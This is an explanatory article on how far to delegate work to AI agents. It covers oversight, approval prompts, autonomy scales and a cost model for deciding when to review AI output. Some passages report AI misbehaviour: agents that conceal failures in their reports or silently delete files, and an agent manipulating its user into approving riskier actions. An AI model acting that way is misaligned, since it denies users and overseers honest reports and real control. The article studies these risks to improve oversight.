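# How much to delegate to AI while keeping human responsibility and attention

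## What is handed over and what the person keeps

Delegating to AI means having an AI system do work on a person's behalf. The system often uses that person's own email, files and bank card, and the person remains responsible for the results. How much to delegate therefore depends both on how capable the system is and on how much of the work the person can still follow, check and stop in the time available.

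For example, a purchasing manager at a small food company needs a new supplier of cardboard boxes and asks an AI agent to compare offers from five suppliers, draft a contract with the best one and send it. The agent compares the prices and delivery times in the suppliers' emails, picks a supplier, fills in the company's standard contract and sends it at eleven at night. By morning the supplier has signed a contract with one zero too many in the quantity.

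That request involved four distinct things. Execution is carrying out the steps that produce the result, which here were reading, comparing, drafting and sending. Decision authority is the right to settle what is done, including the right to refuse a supplier or withdraw an offer. Oversight is watching, checking, correcting or stopping the work. Responsibility is having to answer for the outcome, morally, legally or within the company. The agent executed the task and also chose the supplier, since the manager had not reserved that choice. Nobody oversaw the work, and the manager is responsible for the boxes.

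People who do their own work hold execution, authority, oversight and responsibility together. Delegation can transfer any one of these without the others. If the agent compares suppliers and drafts the contract, but the manager picks the supplier, reads the contract and sends it, only execution has moved. If the manager lets the agent settle any contract under €5,000 and watches it do so, the manager has given up authority over small contracts but kept oversight. Oversight can pass to someone who neither executes nor decides, such as a legal colleague who reads every draft but cannot sign. Responsibility can move even when the work stays the same. If the manager goes on leave and a deputy takes over, the agent keeps running under the same limits, but the deputy now has to explain its mistakes.

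Definitions of delegation differ on whether they include the transfer of responsibility. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, includes the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability in its definition of delegating well. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) defines delegation as the transfer of authority to execute a task. The narrower definition is more useful for asking how much to delegate because it leaves open whether responsibility was transferred with the task, which it usually isn't when the task goes to software.

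### Agents that act through a person's accounts

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that produces text in reply to text. Software around the model treats some of that text as commands, such as opening a page, searching an inbox or sending a message. It carries them out and feeds the results back to the model, which then produces the next command. The cycle repeats until the model reports that it has finished or something stops it. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) uses email to show how an agent differs from a chatbot. A chatbot helps with the wording of a reply, while an agent can receive a colleague's message, work out what its user might want to answer, and send the answer.

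Muse, which Meta launched in the United States in September 2026, reads its user's email, books travel, fills in forms and pays with the user's card. It keeps working after the user closes the app. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) describes a separate system, Sentinel, that stands between Muse and the internet. Sentinel separates permission to read from permission to change things, lets low-risk tasks through, and asks the user before anything consequential. It has therefore taken over part of the user's oversight of Muse, and the user is asked only about the actions it holds back. Meta also keeps an audit trail of every action, which people can check afterwards if they take the time to read it.

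OpenAI's Dots, launched later the same month, work in much the same way. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), each dot has its own computer and acts across whatever apps the user connects, while the user sets goals and defines what the dot may do on its own. Since December, dots have also been able to sign in to websites with stored passwords (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026). In one use advertised in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less and checks the shop's price-match policy. It does both without supervision, but starts a refund request only once the user approves.

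OpenAI writes that dots "take on ongoing responsibility". Here responsibility means a standing duty, like watching the bills. If a dot botches a refund claim, the user has to sort things out with the shop. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has compared handing work to dots with handing it to "a high agency engineer or a chief of staff", in a speech covered by CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. The comparison describes carrying out the work reasonably well, but it fits responsibility badly, since a chief of staff, unlike a dot, has to account for a mistake and can lose the job over it.

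### Approving, watching and reviewing

The most common way to leave a decision to a person is the approval prompt, in which the software shows the user a single action and waits for them to allow or refuse it before the agent goes ahead. In programming, these prompts typically appear before the agent runs a command, modifies a file or reaches an outside resource, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 18 software practitioners about such requests and then surveyed 115. In shopping, the obvious place for a prompt is the checkout. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports Meta's assurance that Muse must ask again before every purchase, even in shops the user has already linked and with card details on file.

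*Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a paper on building software around agents, describes several ways to trigger a request for human review. Developers can fix in advance which actions always need review, the agent can ask when it is uncertain or an instruction is unclear, and a coordinating program can call for a person when it detects unusual behaviour or rising costs. A fixed rule such as "ask before sending any contract" applies every time, but a prompt that depends on the agent's own uncertainty never appears when the agent is confidently wrong, as it may be when it has misread a quantity.

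The answer to a prompt also carries less information than it seems to. If the manager refuses to let the contract go out without giving a reason, the agent can't tell whether the supplier is unacceptable, a clause needs changing, or the manager wants to stop buying boxes. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish rejecting one action from rejecting a whole approach. They also warn against treating a run of approvals as a settled preference, because people may approve out of fatigue.

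A person who does not want to approve every action can watch the agent work and interrupt it if necessary, or review the finished work. Products combine these approaches. ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI system that operates a web browser, asks the user to confirm high-impact actions and has a "watch mode" for certain sites, where OpenAI requires the user to supervise. AARP notes that the user can also take over the browser at any moment, and recalls that Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, once spent $31 on a dozen eggs. The new activity view for dots likewise lets users monitor, stop or redirect background work.

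People often call all of this "human in the loop", which obscures large differences in what the human can see. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example of a person who approves a high-level plan and therefore cannot catch an error in the details of a single command. In the case of the boxes, "Compare five offers, draft a contract with the best supplier, send it" was a good plan, but the extra zero did not appear in it. A prompt at the moment of sending, with the contract attached, would have shown the manager the number, though the manager might not have read it. A manager who was supposed to watch the work would have caught the error only by looking at the screen at eleven at night. A manager reviewing the work in the morning would have caught it several hours after the supplier had the contract.

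The timing of review matters most when an action cannot be undone. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email with sending one to an outsider, and want stricter controls on sending. The manager can therefore let the agent draft the contract but should be the one to send it, after reviewing the finished version and before anyone is bound by it.

Even a careful review at that point covers only the product, not how the agent arrived at it. The contract might be flawless even though the agent, seeking a discount, forwarded one supplier's confidential quote to another. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch an agent's errors. They point to agents that silently edit or delete files, expose private data, or give reports that conceal failures. This is the main reason they want supervision during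 the work as well as after it.

Some oversight takes place before the agent starts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an exploratory study of developers who use software agents, found that they set limits in advance and drafted plans with the agent, as well as monitoring it in real time and reviewing its output. A spending limit or a ban on contacting certain people needs attention only when it is set, and then applies to every later action. But somebody has to think of each rule beforehand, and few managers would think to make one against an extra zero in a number.

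### Attention and the cost of checking

Attention here means the limited time and concentration a person can give to the work. Either can run out while the other remains. For example, a manager who has read contracts all afternoon will read the last one badly, even with plenty of time left.

Overseeing an agent demands a lot of attention. According to Mitchell and colleagues, a conscientious overseer would have to keep in mind the agent's written reasoning, the tools it selects, the details it passes to them, its changing plans and the content it produces, all of which arrive faster than a person can meaningfully review them. The overseer is usually also the user, with their own goal to attend to. Adding a second agent doubles the material to review without giving the overseer any more time.

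Delegation saves effort only if checking the work takes less effort than doing it. If comparing the offers and drafting the contract takes the manager three hours by hand, then spending ten minutes instructing the agent and forty reading the contract against the winning offer saves more than two hours. But the manager would not notice in that check if the agent had misread another supplier's price and so picked the wrong winner. To find that out, the manager has to compare all five offers again, which takes most of the three hours, so the saving came largely from skipping that comparison.

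Some users report that delegating to AI saves them no time. Mittal and colleagues describe a Reddit user who supervises most of an agent's actions because it so often strays from the request, and who finds that the whole process takes several times longer than doing the job alone. The researchers acknowledge that Reddit overrepresents frustrated users, so the post shows that this happens but not how often. Tomašev and colleagues note that in high-consequence work, rigorous monitoring could add so much overhead that delegating to a human would be cheaper. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment in which 36 participants oversaw agents, concludes that exhaustive review "would forfeit the point of delegation".

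Responsibility, by contrast, is a reason to check more. Holding someone answerable for an outcome normally assumes they had some ability to know what was happening and do something about it, though philosophers and courts differ on how much. The manager who checks nothing saves the most time but has the least to say when the finance director asks about the boxes, though "I could have looked" would at least be honest. A manager whose agent sent the contract within seconds, with no prompt and no record, cannot say even that, and it becomes hard to see what the manager is answerable for beyond having switched the agent on. Mitchell and colleagues think current products leave many users near that position, because users are told in guidelines and interface messages to audit, review and double-check but have virtually no effective way to do so.

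Adding more approval prompts is a poor solution. *Agent-Native Applications* notes that excessive oversight reduces the efficiency gained by delegating, and that the quality of review can fall when requests come too often or under time pressure. Past some point, an extra prompt also makes the manager's answers to the other prompts worse.

### From supervisory control to open-ended tasks

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In the 1960s Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied how a person on Earth might operate a mechanical arm on the Moon. Radio signals take more than two seconds to make the round trip, so an operator steering the arm directly has to keep moving it, waiting and looking. The remedy was to give a computer on the Moon a short goal and let it control the movements using its own sensors, while the person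 watched and stepped in when needed. Sheridan called this supervisory control, and later divided the supervisor's job into planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the result. This work led to numbered scales of automation. It also led to the worry that supervisors lose the skills they need for stepping in, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out in 1983. More recently, *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum and colleagues, 2026) combines supervisory control with management theory and an account of responsibility as answerability.

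The operator of a mechanical arm knew the kinds of mistakes it could make, such as gripping too hard or missing an object. Earlier automated systems, as Mittal and colleagues put it, worked within a fixed set of actions and a predefined workflow. Agents based on language models take vague instructions in ordinary language and can choose from a far wider range of actions, such as writing to a supplier. Developers cannot list every possible sequence of actions in advance, so testing before release leaves gaps, and noticing problems is partly up to the user.

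Incomplete instructions are the larger change. "Find us a cheaper box supplier and get the contract out by Friday" leaves out whether late delivery is worse than a high price, whether a two-year term is acceptable, and whether the agent may tell one supplier what another has offered. A manager who tried to write all that down would still forget something. The agent decides whatever the request leaves open. Mittal and colleagues find that it uses this discretion when it interprets the request and plans, when it chooses its actions, and when it decides how to report what it did. Discretion over the report complicates oversight, because the report is often the main thing the person reads.

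Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from organisation theory for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without critical thought. They argue that for current AI systems this range includes nearly every instruction that does not trigger a safety rule. They want agents to stop and question a request when its context makes it ambiguous. A new employee, for example, would probably ask about an unclear quantity. Each question would take a little more of the manager's attention.

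Mittal and colleagues cite research by Pochampally and colleagues on what the latter call "delegation regret". Users often regretted delegating when an agent exceeded the authority they had meant to give it, even when they rated the finished task a success. For example, the manager may get the right number of boxes at a good price but still have wanted to choose the supplier.

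## Scales of delegation, from advice to unsupervised work

A manager who wants to choose the supplier has to tell the agent beforehand how much it may do on its own. Engineers have written numbered scales for setting such limits since the 1970s. Each step on a scale is a delegation level, which sets how much the machine does and when the person gets involved. The scales measure different things, so the box purchase ranks near the top of some and has no definite place on another.

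### Ten levels and four functions

The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, and described ten ways to divide the work between an operator and a computer. In the wording that later papers usually reproduce, the person at level 1 makes every decision and takes every action unaided. At level 2 the computer offers a complete set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action before acting. At level 7 it acts and then must inform the person. At level 8 it informs the person only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores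 the person.

An agent that asks for approval before it acts works at level 5. The agent that sent the contract at eleven at night worked at level 7 if it reported to the manager afterwards, or at level 8 if it only left a log for the manager to open.

The ten steps measure several different things. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the person sees, levels 5 and 6 in how the person can prevent an action, and levels 7 to 10 mostly in what the person learns afterwards. Neighbouring levels can also have the same effect in practice. If the agent had given the sleeping manager fifteen minutes to veto the contract, it would have worked at level 6, but the manager could not have stopped it, just as at level 7.

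Two decades later Sheridan returned to the problem with the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000) distinguished four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. Designers can automate each to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic.

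Suppose two managers use the same approval prompt. The first has the agent read all the suppliers' emails, compare the offers and recommend one, and the agent sends the contract once the manager approves. The second reads the emails and compares the offers by hand, asks the agent only which offer to take, and then approves. Both arrangements are level 5 on the 1978 scale, but they differ sharply on the four functions, because gathering and analysis are almost fully automatic in the first and manual in the second. If the agent misreads a price, the second manager has a good chance of noticing, while the first will approve a recommendation based on the wrong figure, with nothing on the screen to contradict it.

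Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose the degree of automation for each function mainly by its effects on the operator's mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skill. They treated the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action as secondary criteria.

The four functions suit a control room better than they suit an agent, which repeats all four many times within one request. For an agent, "deciding" includes both choosing a supplier and choosing which email to open next, so whoever rates the agent has to specify which decisions count.

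### Five roles for the user

A newer scale avoids that difficulty by describing what the user still has to do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) illustrates its five levels with a single request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

At L1 the user is an operator, who plans the research and opens the websites while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on demand. At L2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work, but the user can take over any part at any time. At L3 the user is a consultant. The agent plans and does most of the work but asks the user which literature to explore further. The user can pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to take control directly.

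At L4 the user is an approver. The agent turns to the user only when it gets stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. When writing a report, it picks a format and asks the user to confirm it, whereas an L3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report. At L5 the user is an observer who can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues warn of "meaningless rubber stamping" at L4, where users who seldom take part may stop paying attention and approve actions they did not intend. An agent whose aims conflict with its user's could exploit this by gradually persuading the user to approve riskier actions. Feng and colleagues pose these as open questions and offer no data, though Salerno and colleagues raise a similar concern about approvals given out of fatigue. An L4 agent also has to recognise which actions are consequential,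 and it may not recognise that an extra zero in a quantity makes an action consequential. At L5, small errors may compound over many steps with nobody to correct them. Feng and colleagues still see a use for L5 in closed test environments and where the material is so complex that human intervention would make the result worse.

Real products combine these roles. A dot asks for approval before requesting a refund, as an L4 agent would, but its user can also redirect it halfway through, which is closer to L3.

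### Autonomy as a design choice

In the research example, the model, tools and computer stay the same at all five levels, and only the arrangement with the user changes. Feng and colleagues use this to argue that autonomy is a design decision separable from capability. They define autonomy as how far developers have designed an agent to operate without its user. A highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent that can only use a calculator has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day without supervision. So a company that installs a better model need not give its employees less say.

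Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates" to make such choices binding. An outside body would test an agent and certify the highest level at which it may operate, given its tools and surroundings. A developer who added a new tool would have to renew the certificate.

Their proposed test fits the argument less well. The tester first runs the agent with no help, then adds approvals, then consultation and so on, until the agent passes a set share of the tasks. The least help it needs to pass determines its level. But a better model needs less help, so switching to one could raise the measured level even if the developer didn't change when the agent consults its user. Because the test measures how much autonomy an agent could manage, which depends largely on its capability, a certificate should also cover how much autonomy the developer has given it.

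### How much involvement workers want

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) rates tasks by how much human involvement they need. On its Human Agency Scale, unlike the other scales, a higher number means more for the person to do. At H1 the agent handles the task on its own, and at H2 it needs minimal human input to perform at its best. At H3 the person and the agent are equal partners and do better together than either would alone. At H4 the agent requires human input to complete the task, and at H5 it cannot function without continuous human involvement. Shao and colleagues do not consider higher levels better in themselves.

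The survey ran from January to May 2025 and covered 1,500 workers in 104 occupations in the United States. The 844 tasks came from a US Department of Labor database, and people can do all of them on a computer and do them at least monthly. Workers first talked about their jobs in a short recorded interview. They then rated only tasks they knew, after considering how much each one involved physical action, uncertainty, expertise and dealing with other people. Separately, 52 AI researchers and practitioners rated the same tasks, with at least two rating each task.

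H3 was the workers' dominant choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. Editors were the only group who mostly chose H5. Workers and experts chose the same level for just 26.9% of tasks. For 47.5%, workers chose a higher level of human involvement than the experts thought necessary, and for about a quarter they chose a lower one. The experts put 16 occupations mainly at H1, including computer programmers, proofreaders and travel agents.

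Shao and colleagues asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", but describe the answers as the levels workers desired. A worker who wants to keep a task and one who doubts that AI can do it might both answer H4. Such doubt probably explains part of the gap between workers and experts. About 28% of participants voiced fears or other negative feelings about AI in the interview, and the most common concern among them, at 45%, was whether AI is accurate or reliable enough. The scale also doesn't separate doing the work from checking it. Someone who would let the agent do everything and then check the result could choose H3, as could someone who would do half the work.

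The experts' ratings are an imperfect standard too. Their agreement was 0.51 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and they were judging the AI of early 2025. Workers also disagreed about how much they wanted AI to take over each task completely. After Shao and colleagues accounted for demographics and attitudes, differences between tasks explained only about 5% of the remaining variation in those answers. The average answer for "preparing a budget" may therefore not reflect the views of most people who prepare budgets.

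| Scale | Steps | What changes from step to step | The box purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | 1 to 10 | Options offered, power to prevent an action, information afterwards | 7, or 8 if the agent only kept a log |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | Manual to automatic, for four functions | How far the system gathers, analyses, decides and acts | Automatic on all four |
| Feng and colleagues | L1 to L5 | The user's role | L5, or L4 if the agent could have asked for approval |
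| Shao and colleagues | H1 to H5 | Human involvement the task needs | Open, since it depends on the task and the rater |

### Objections to levels

In 2012 a task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Department of Defense, urged the department to stop debating how to define levels of autonomy. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) supported that recommendation. A military mission consists of many functions, which change during the mission and often run at the same time. People and machines may divide each function differently, and a single level of autonomy for the whole mission hides those differences. The same is true of buying boxes, where an agent may be reading new offers unsupervised while it waits for permission to send a contract.

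Rating the parts of delegation separately helps. *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the authority to carry out a task, to break it into subtasks, to start new tasks and to rearrange the collaboration. The same agent can have more authority in one task or context than in another. Sheridan and Verplank's levels do not cover who starts a task, which matters when a dot notices a price drop nobody asked it to look for. But the paper then combines the four kinds of authority into five levels, and at every level where an agent may start tasks, it may also carry them out. An agent that may open a task, such as chasing an unpaid invoice, but must leave the work to a person fits none of the five.

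Bradshaw and colleagues also argue that autonomy is more than one quantity. It can mean self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, or self-directedness, freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA let them, because the consequences of failure were so serious that a sizeable team of engineers managed them closely. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance, and they call giving a machine more freedom than it can handle over-trust. Feng and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, between capability and autonomy, but their scale measures only autonomy. A level on it shows how much freedom an agent has, but not whether the agent can handle that freedom.

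Levels also leave out the stakes and the quality of the supervision. An agent that asks before sending works at level 5 whether it sends a lunch invitation or a two-year contract, and whether the manager checks the contract against the winning offer or taps "allow" without reading it. Feng and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They write that an agent that can earn money alone and one that can do so after a single easy approval pose similar risks despite their different levels.

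Computer scientist Ben Shneiderman disputes the assumption that people must lose control as machines do more. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he plots automation on one axis and human control on the other. A mousetrap has little of either. A piano leaves almost everything to the player, as players want, and an airbag must inflate without human input. A camera can automate a great deal while the photographer still decides what to photograph. Shneiderman thinks designers should often aim for both high automation and high control, especially in complex tasks that they understand poorly.

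He also warns against both too much automation and too much human control. Boeing left an automatic flight-control system on the 737 MAX out of the user manual and did not train pilots to override it. Without automatic speed limits, a train driver can take a curve too fast. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), an overview of the field, calls these failures over-automation and over-control.

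Like the camera, an agent could do more while leaving the manager in control. It could compare fifty offers instead of five, show each price beside the sentence it came from, and let the manager choose a different offer. The manager would do less work and have more control over the result. But Shneiderman's scheme has no axis for attention, and the extra control helps little if the manager doesn't read the comparison.

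Bradshaw's group and Shneiderman disagree about what should replace levels. Bradshaw and colleagues want machines to be team players whose actions people can observe and predict. Shneiderman insists that computers are not teammates and that designers should build devices for people to operate.

Human-factors researchers have also questioned whether levels predict how people behave. In a reply to David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models of types and levels may not describe what operators do in complex systems, so that the models' predictions fail to match observations of real work. A designer may therefore be unable to tell from the chosen level how much the supervisor will notice.

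### Why people still use levels

Levels are more useful for setting rules than for making predictions. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published descriptions "more seriously than were expected", and the Defense Science Board objected chiefly to using them as a roadmap for development. A rule needs a cutoff, and a role that people can recognise is a practical one. For example, a company can forbid agents above L3 from contacting outsiders, and its buyers can tell whether an agent has consulted them.

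The best-known precedent is the engineering society SAE's six levels of driving automation, from 0, where the driver controls everything, to 5, where the car can drive wherever a human could. Shneiderman lists them as an example of misleading one-dimensional thinking, while *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) cites them as evidence that a scale can serve as a basis for regulation and industry practice. Both can be right, because the levels describe only crudely how people and cars share the driving, but they do mark where the driver's duties change. At level 3, for instance, the driver can hand safety-critical functions to the car under certain conditions.

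Users of agents would benefit from similar markers. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent. Others hesitated to give it instructions because they didn't know how far it would go. With a label such as "approver", users would at least know what to expect. To compare agents more fully, Lassiter and Bent use five dimensions, including autonomy, learning and goal-directed behaviour.

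Liu and colleagues' framework, meant for organisations that build their own agents, combines levels with separate ratings of the stakes. It classes Feng and colleagues' L1 and L2 as low risk, L3 and L4 as medium and L5 as high. It also scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including how easily people can undo its actions, how many people a mistake could affect and how sensitive its data are. A 3 on any dimension puts the agent in the high-risk tier, where the recommended controls include outside validation. The purchasing agent belongs in this tier at any level because it can complete transactions and deal with other companies. An L3 or L4 rating affects an agent's tier only in borderline cases between low and medium risk.

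Liu and colleagues demonstrate the scoring on an illustrative example, which does not test whether the tiers predict harm. The framework also does not measure the quality of supervision. An agent gets the lowest risk score on autonomy, one of the twelve dimensions, when a person must be involved in every action, even if that person approves two hundred requests a day without reading them.

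## Deciding which tasks to delegate, review or do oneself

A manager who needs a high-risk contract can write it by hand, spend an hour reading an agent's draft, or let the draft go out unread. Knowing that the contract is high-risk isn't enough to choose between these, because the choice depends on how often the agent and the manager make mistakes, how many of the agent's mistakes the manager would catch, how much harm an uncaught mistake would do, and how valuable the manager's time is. Even rough estimates help the manager see which of these factors matters most.

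### A simple cost model

Suppose the AI's work contains an error with probability p, and an uncaught error costs L dollars. Reviewing the work takes t minutes and catches a share d of the errors, which is the catch rate. Doing the task by hand takes T minutes, and the person makes an error with probability h. A minute of the person's time is worth w dollars. The three options then have these expected costs:

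- delegating without review: pL
- delegating with review: tw + p(1 − d)L
- doing it oneself: Tw + hL

The model leaves out AI fees and the cost of fixing errors that the review catches. The table applies the model to four invented tasks, counting each minute as $1.

| Task | p | d | L | t | T | h | Unchecked | Reviewed | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine emails | 0.02 | 0.9 | $50 | 10 | 60 | 0.01 | $1 | $10.10 | $60.50 |
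| Reconciliation | 0.1 | 0.8 | $500 | 20 | 90 | 0.05 | $50 | $30 | $115 |
| Contract | 0.05 | 0.6 | $20,000 | 60 | 240 | 0.02 | $1,000 | $460 | $640 |
| Hard memo | 0.3 | 0.3 | $3,000 | 45 | 300 | 0.1 | $900 | $675 | $600 |

The manager should let the emails go out unchecked, since ten minutes of reading would prevent an expected loss of only 90 cents. The manager should review the contract and the reconciliation, in which the agent matches the company's books against its bank statements. The manager should write the memo by hand, even though it takes five hours, because a review would miss 70% of the AI's errors and the manager makes only a third as many errors as the AI.

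The result for the contract depends heavily on the catch rate. If the manager reads the draft late in the day and catches only 20% of errors, delegating with review costs $860, compared with $640 for writing the contract by hand. The two options cost the same at a catch rate of 42%, so a small change around that point determines whether the manager should delegate the whole draft or none of it.

In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) prove that when checking takes effort, delegation generally shows abrupt jumps between workers of similar ability. In their model, a worker chooses how often to delegate and how much effort to put into checking. The best choice is almost always to delegate everything or nothing, so two workers who differ only slightly in how well they catch errors can end up working in completely different ways. The change is more gradual if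 delegation has its own downside that increases as the worker delegates more.

Their model also distinguishes the worker's losses from the employer's. Suppose a faulty contract costs the company $20,000 but causes the manager only $1,000 worth of trouble. The manager's expected cost is $50 for delegating without review, $80 for delegating with review and $260 for writing the contract by hand. The manager therefore sends the contract unread, and the company bears an expected loss of $1,000, which an hour's reading would have more than halved. A manager can make this choice without being lazy or misinformed about the AI. Huang and colleagues show that a more accurate AI can leave the employer worse off, because workers who check badly then stop doing the work by hand. In the model, rewarding workers for observable checking reduces the problem.

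The model also counts time spent working only as a drawback. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) cites research in which people felt less ownership of text they published when an AI had written it for them. A manager who values writing the memo has a reason, apart from error rates, to keep doing it.

### Where to spend scarce minutes

Review takes t minutes and lowers the expected loss from pL to p(1 − d)L, so each minute saves pdL/t dollars. A manager with time to spare should review a task, rather than delegate it unchecked, whenever this figure is higher than w. If there isn't time to review everything, the manager should start with the task that has the highest figure and work down. Reviewing the contract saves $10 a minute, the memo $6, the reconciliation $2 and the emails 9 cents.

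Doing a task by hand also uses scarce minutes. Writing the memo oneself, instead of delegating it unchecked, takes 300 minutes and lowers the expected loss by $600, or $2 for each minute spent. If a minute is worth $1, this is the cheapest option overall. Once a minute is worth more than about $1.30, reviewing the AI's memo costs less, even though more errors get through. *Queue & AI* (2026), a model of an office where people review AI output, gives one reason a minute becomes more valuable: time spent on one review delays every task waiting behind it.

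Ranking by savings per minute can go wrong when a task is worth reviewing only as a whole. Suppose the manager has an hour, and a new ten-minute check would save $12 a minute. Following the ranking, the manager does the check first, has too little time left for the contract, and reviews the memo instead. The check and the memo together save $390, while the contract alone would have saved $600. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, point out that finding the exact best set is a knapsack problem, which means choosing the most valuable items that fit in a bag of limited size. For a handful of tasks, the manager can compare the combinations.

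Park and colleagues rank AI answers by a similar formula, which multiplies the risk of error by its severity and by how readily a reviewer could fix it, then divides by the cost of review. They tested it on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of which contained errors the researchers had planted. The budget allowed review of a fifth of the answers. Ranking by risk alone selected almost as many wrong answers as the formula did, but only about 43 of them could be corrected from the available evidence, compared with 102 under the formula. No people took part in the test. A fixed rule determined which errors counted as correctable, and every review had the same cost, so the results show what a better ranking could achieve if reviewers fixed every correctable error they were given.

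The formula also left more of the severe errors unreviewed. In one run, all 60 answers that distorted the scope of a claim fell below the cutoff for review, because the evidence rarely pointed to a single correction. Ranking by pdL/t also puts a task low if review would catch few of its errors, even when those errors could do great damage. A low rank therefore means that reviewing the task is a poor use of time, not that delegating it unchecked is safe. The manager may have to do such a task by hand or leave it undone.

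Evidence is mixed on whether it helps to consider the human reviewer when ranking cases for review. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) compared ways of choosing cases on 25 reader-task pairs. One method ranked cases by how much the reader's answer was estimated to improve the decision, and another ranked them only by how close a call the decision was for the AI. The first method did better at every review budget under one set of payoffs and led or tied at most budgets under a second. It had no consistent advantage under a third set, which served as a control.

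Reviewers also choose how long to spend on each check, and longer checks catch more errors. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which the chance of missing an error falls exponentially with time. In its example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten to repair, but ten hours to sort out if missed. Checking is then worthwhile only if the AI's error rate is above about 0.85%. A worker who knows the error rate should check for about twelve minutes when it is 10%, and for less than one minute when it is 1%. In both cases, about 0.85% of the finished work still contains an error. Until the AI's error rate falls below that threshold, a better AI saves time without making the finished work more accurate. This result depends on the exponential model, and Lijo finds that it holds only roughly, or fails, when the search is modeled differently.

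### Why difficulty is a poor guide

The hardest tasks are not always the ones most worth reviewing. Difficulty raises the chance of an error (p), but it often lowers the chance that the reviewer catches it (d), because whatever misled the AI can also mislead the reviewer. If p doubles and d halves, a review prevents the same expected loss as before, while more errors get through. The manager should review the contract before the memo, even though the memo is six times as likely to contain an error.

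This problem doesn't show up in averages. Suppose half of the company's contracts are routine, with an error rate of 2% and a catch rate of 90%, and the other half are difficult, with an error rate of 8% and a catch rate of 30%. These average to the 5% and 60% in the table, but most errors occur in the difficult contracts, where the manager catches few of them. Delegating with review therefore costs $640 per contract, the same as writing it by hand, rather than the $460 calculated from the averages. The manager would do better to make separate estimates for the two kinds of contract.

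Huang and colleagues cite studies in which people relied more on AI advice for harder and less predictable tasks, even where the AI was less accurate. But difficulty also makes doing the task oneself less attractive, since h and T rise too. A hard task is worth doing oneself only if the person handles the difficulty much better than the AI does.

### Task attributes and the terms they change

Tomašev and colleagues list ten task characteristics besides difficulty that matter for delegation. They do not use this cost model, but most of the characteristics correspond to one or more of its terms.

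| Characteristic | Effect in the cost model |
|---|---|
| Complexity | Raises p and h, and usually t and T |
| Criticality | Raises L |
| Uncertainty | Raises p and makes it harder to estimate |
| Duration | Can raise p through extra steps, and L if errors surface late |
| Cost | Adds AI fees, which the model leaves out |
| Resource requirements | Add fees, and can raise L if the agent needs wide access |
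| Constraints | Rule out some options, or raise L through penalties |
| Verifiability | Raises d and lowers t |
| Reversibility | Lowers L |
| Contextuality | Can raise p if the agent lacks background, and L if it handles sensitive data |
| Subjectivity | Can raise p and t, since the person has to judge the result and ask for changes |

Being able to undo a mistake can be enough to change the decision. If the supplier lets the company cancel within a week, a mistake in the contract might cost $500 instead of $20,000. Delegating the contract unchecked then costs $25, and reviewing it costs $70. The right to cancel only helps if somebody notices the mistake within the week, so it is worth little for errors discovered at delivery.

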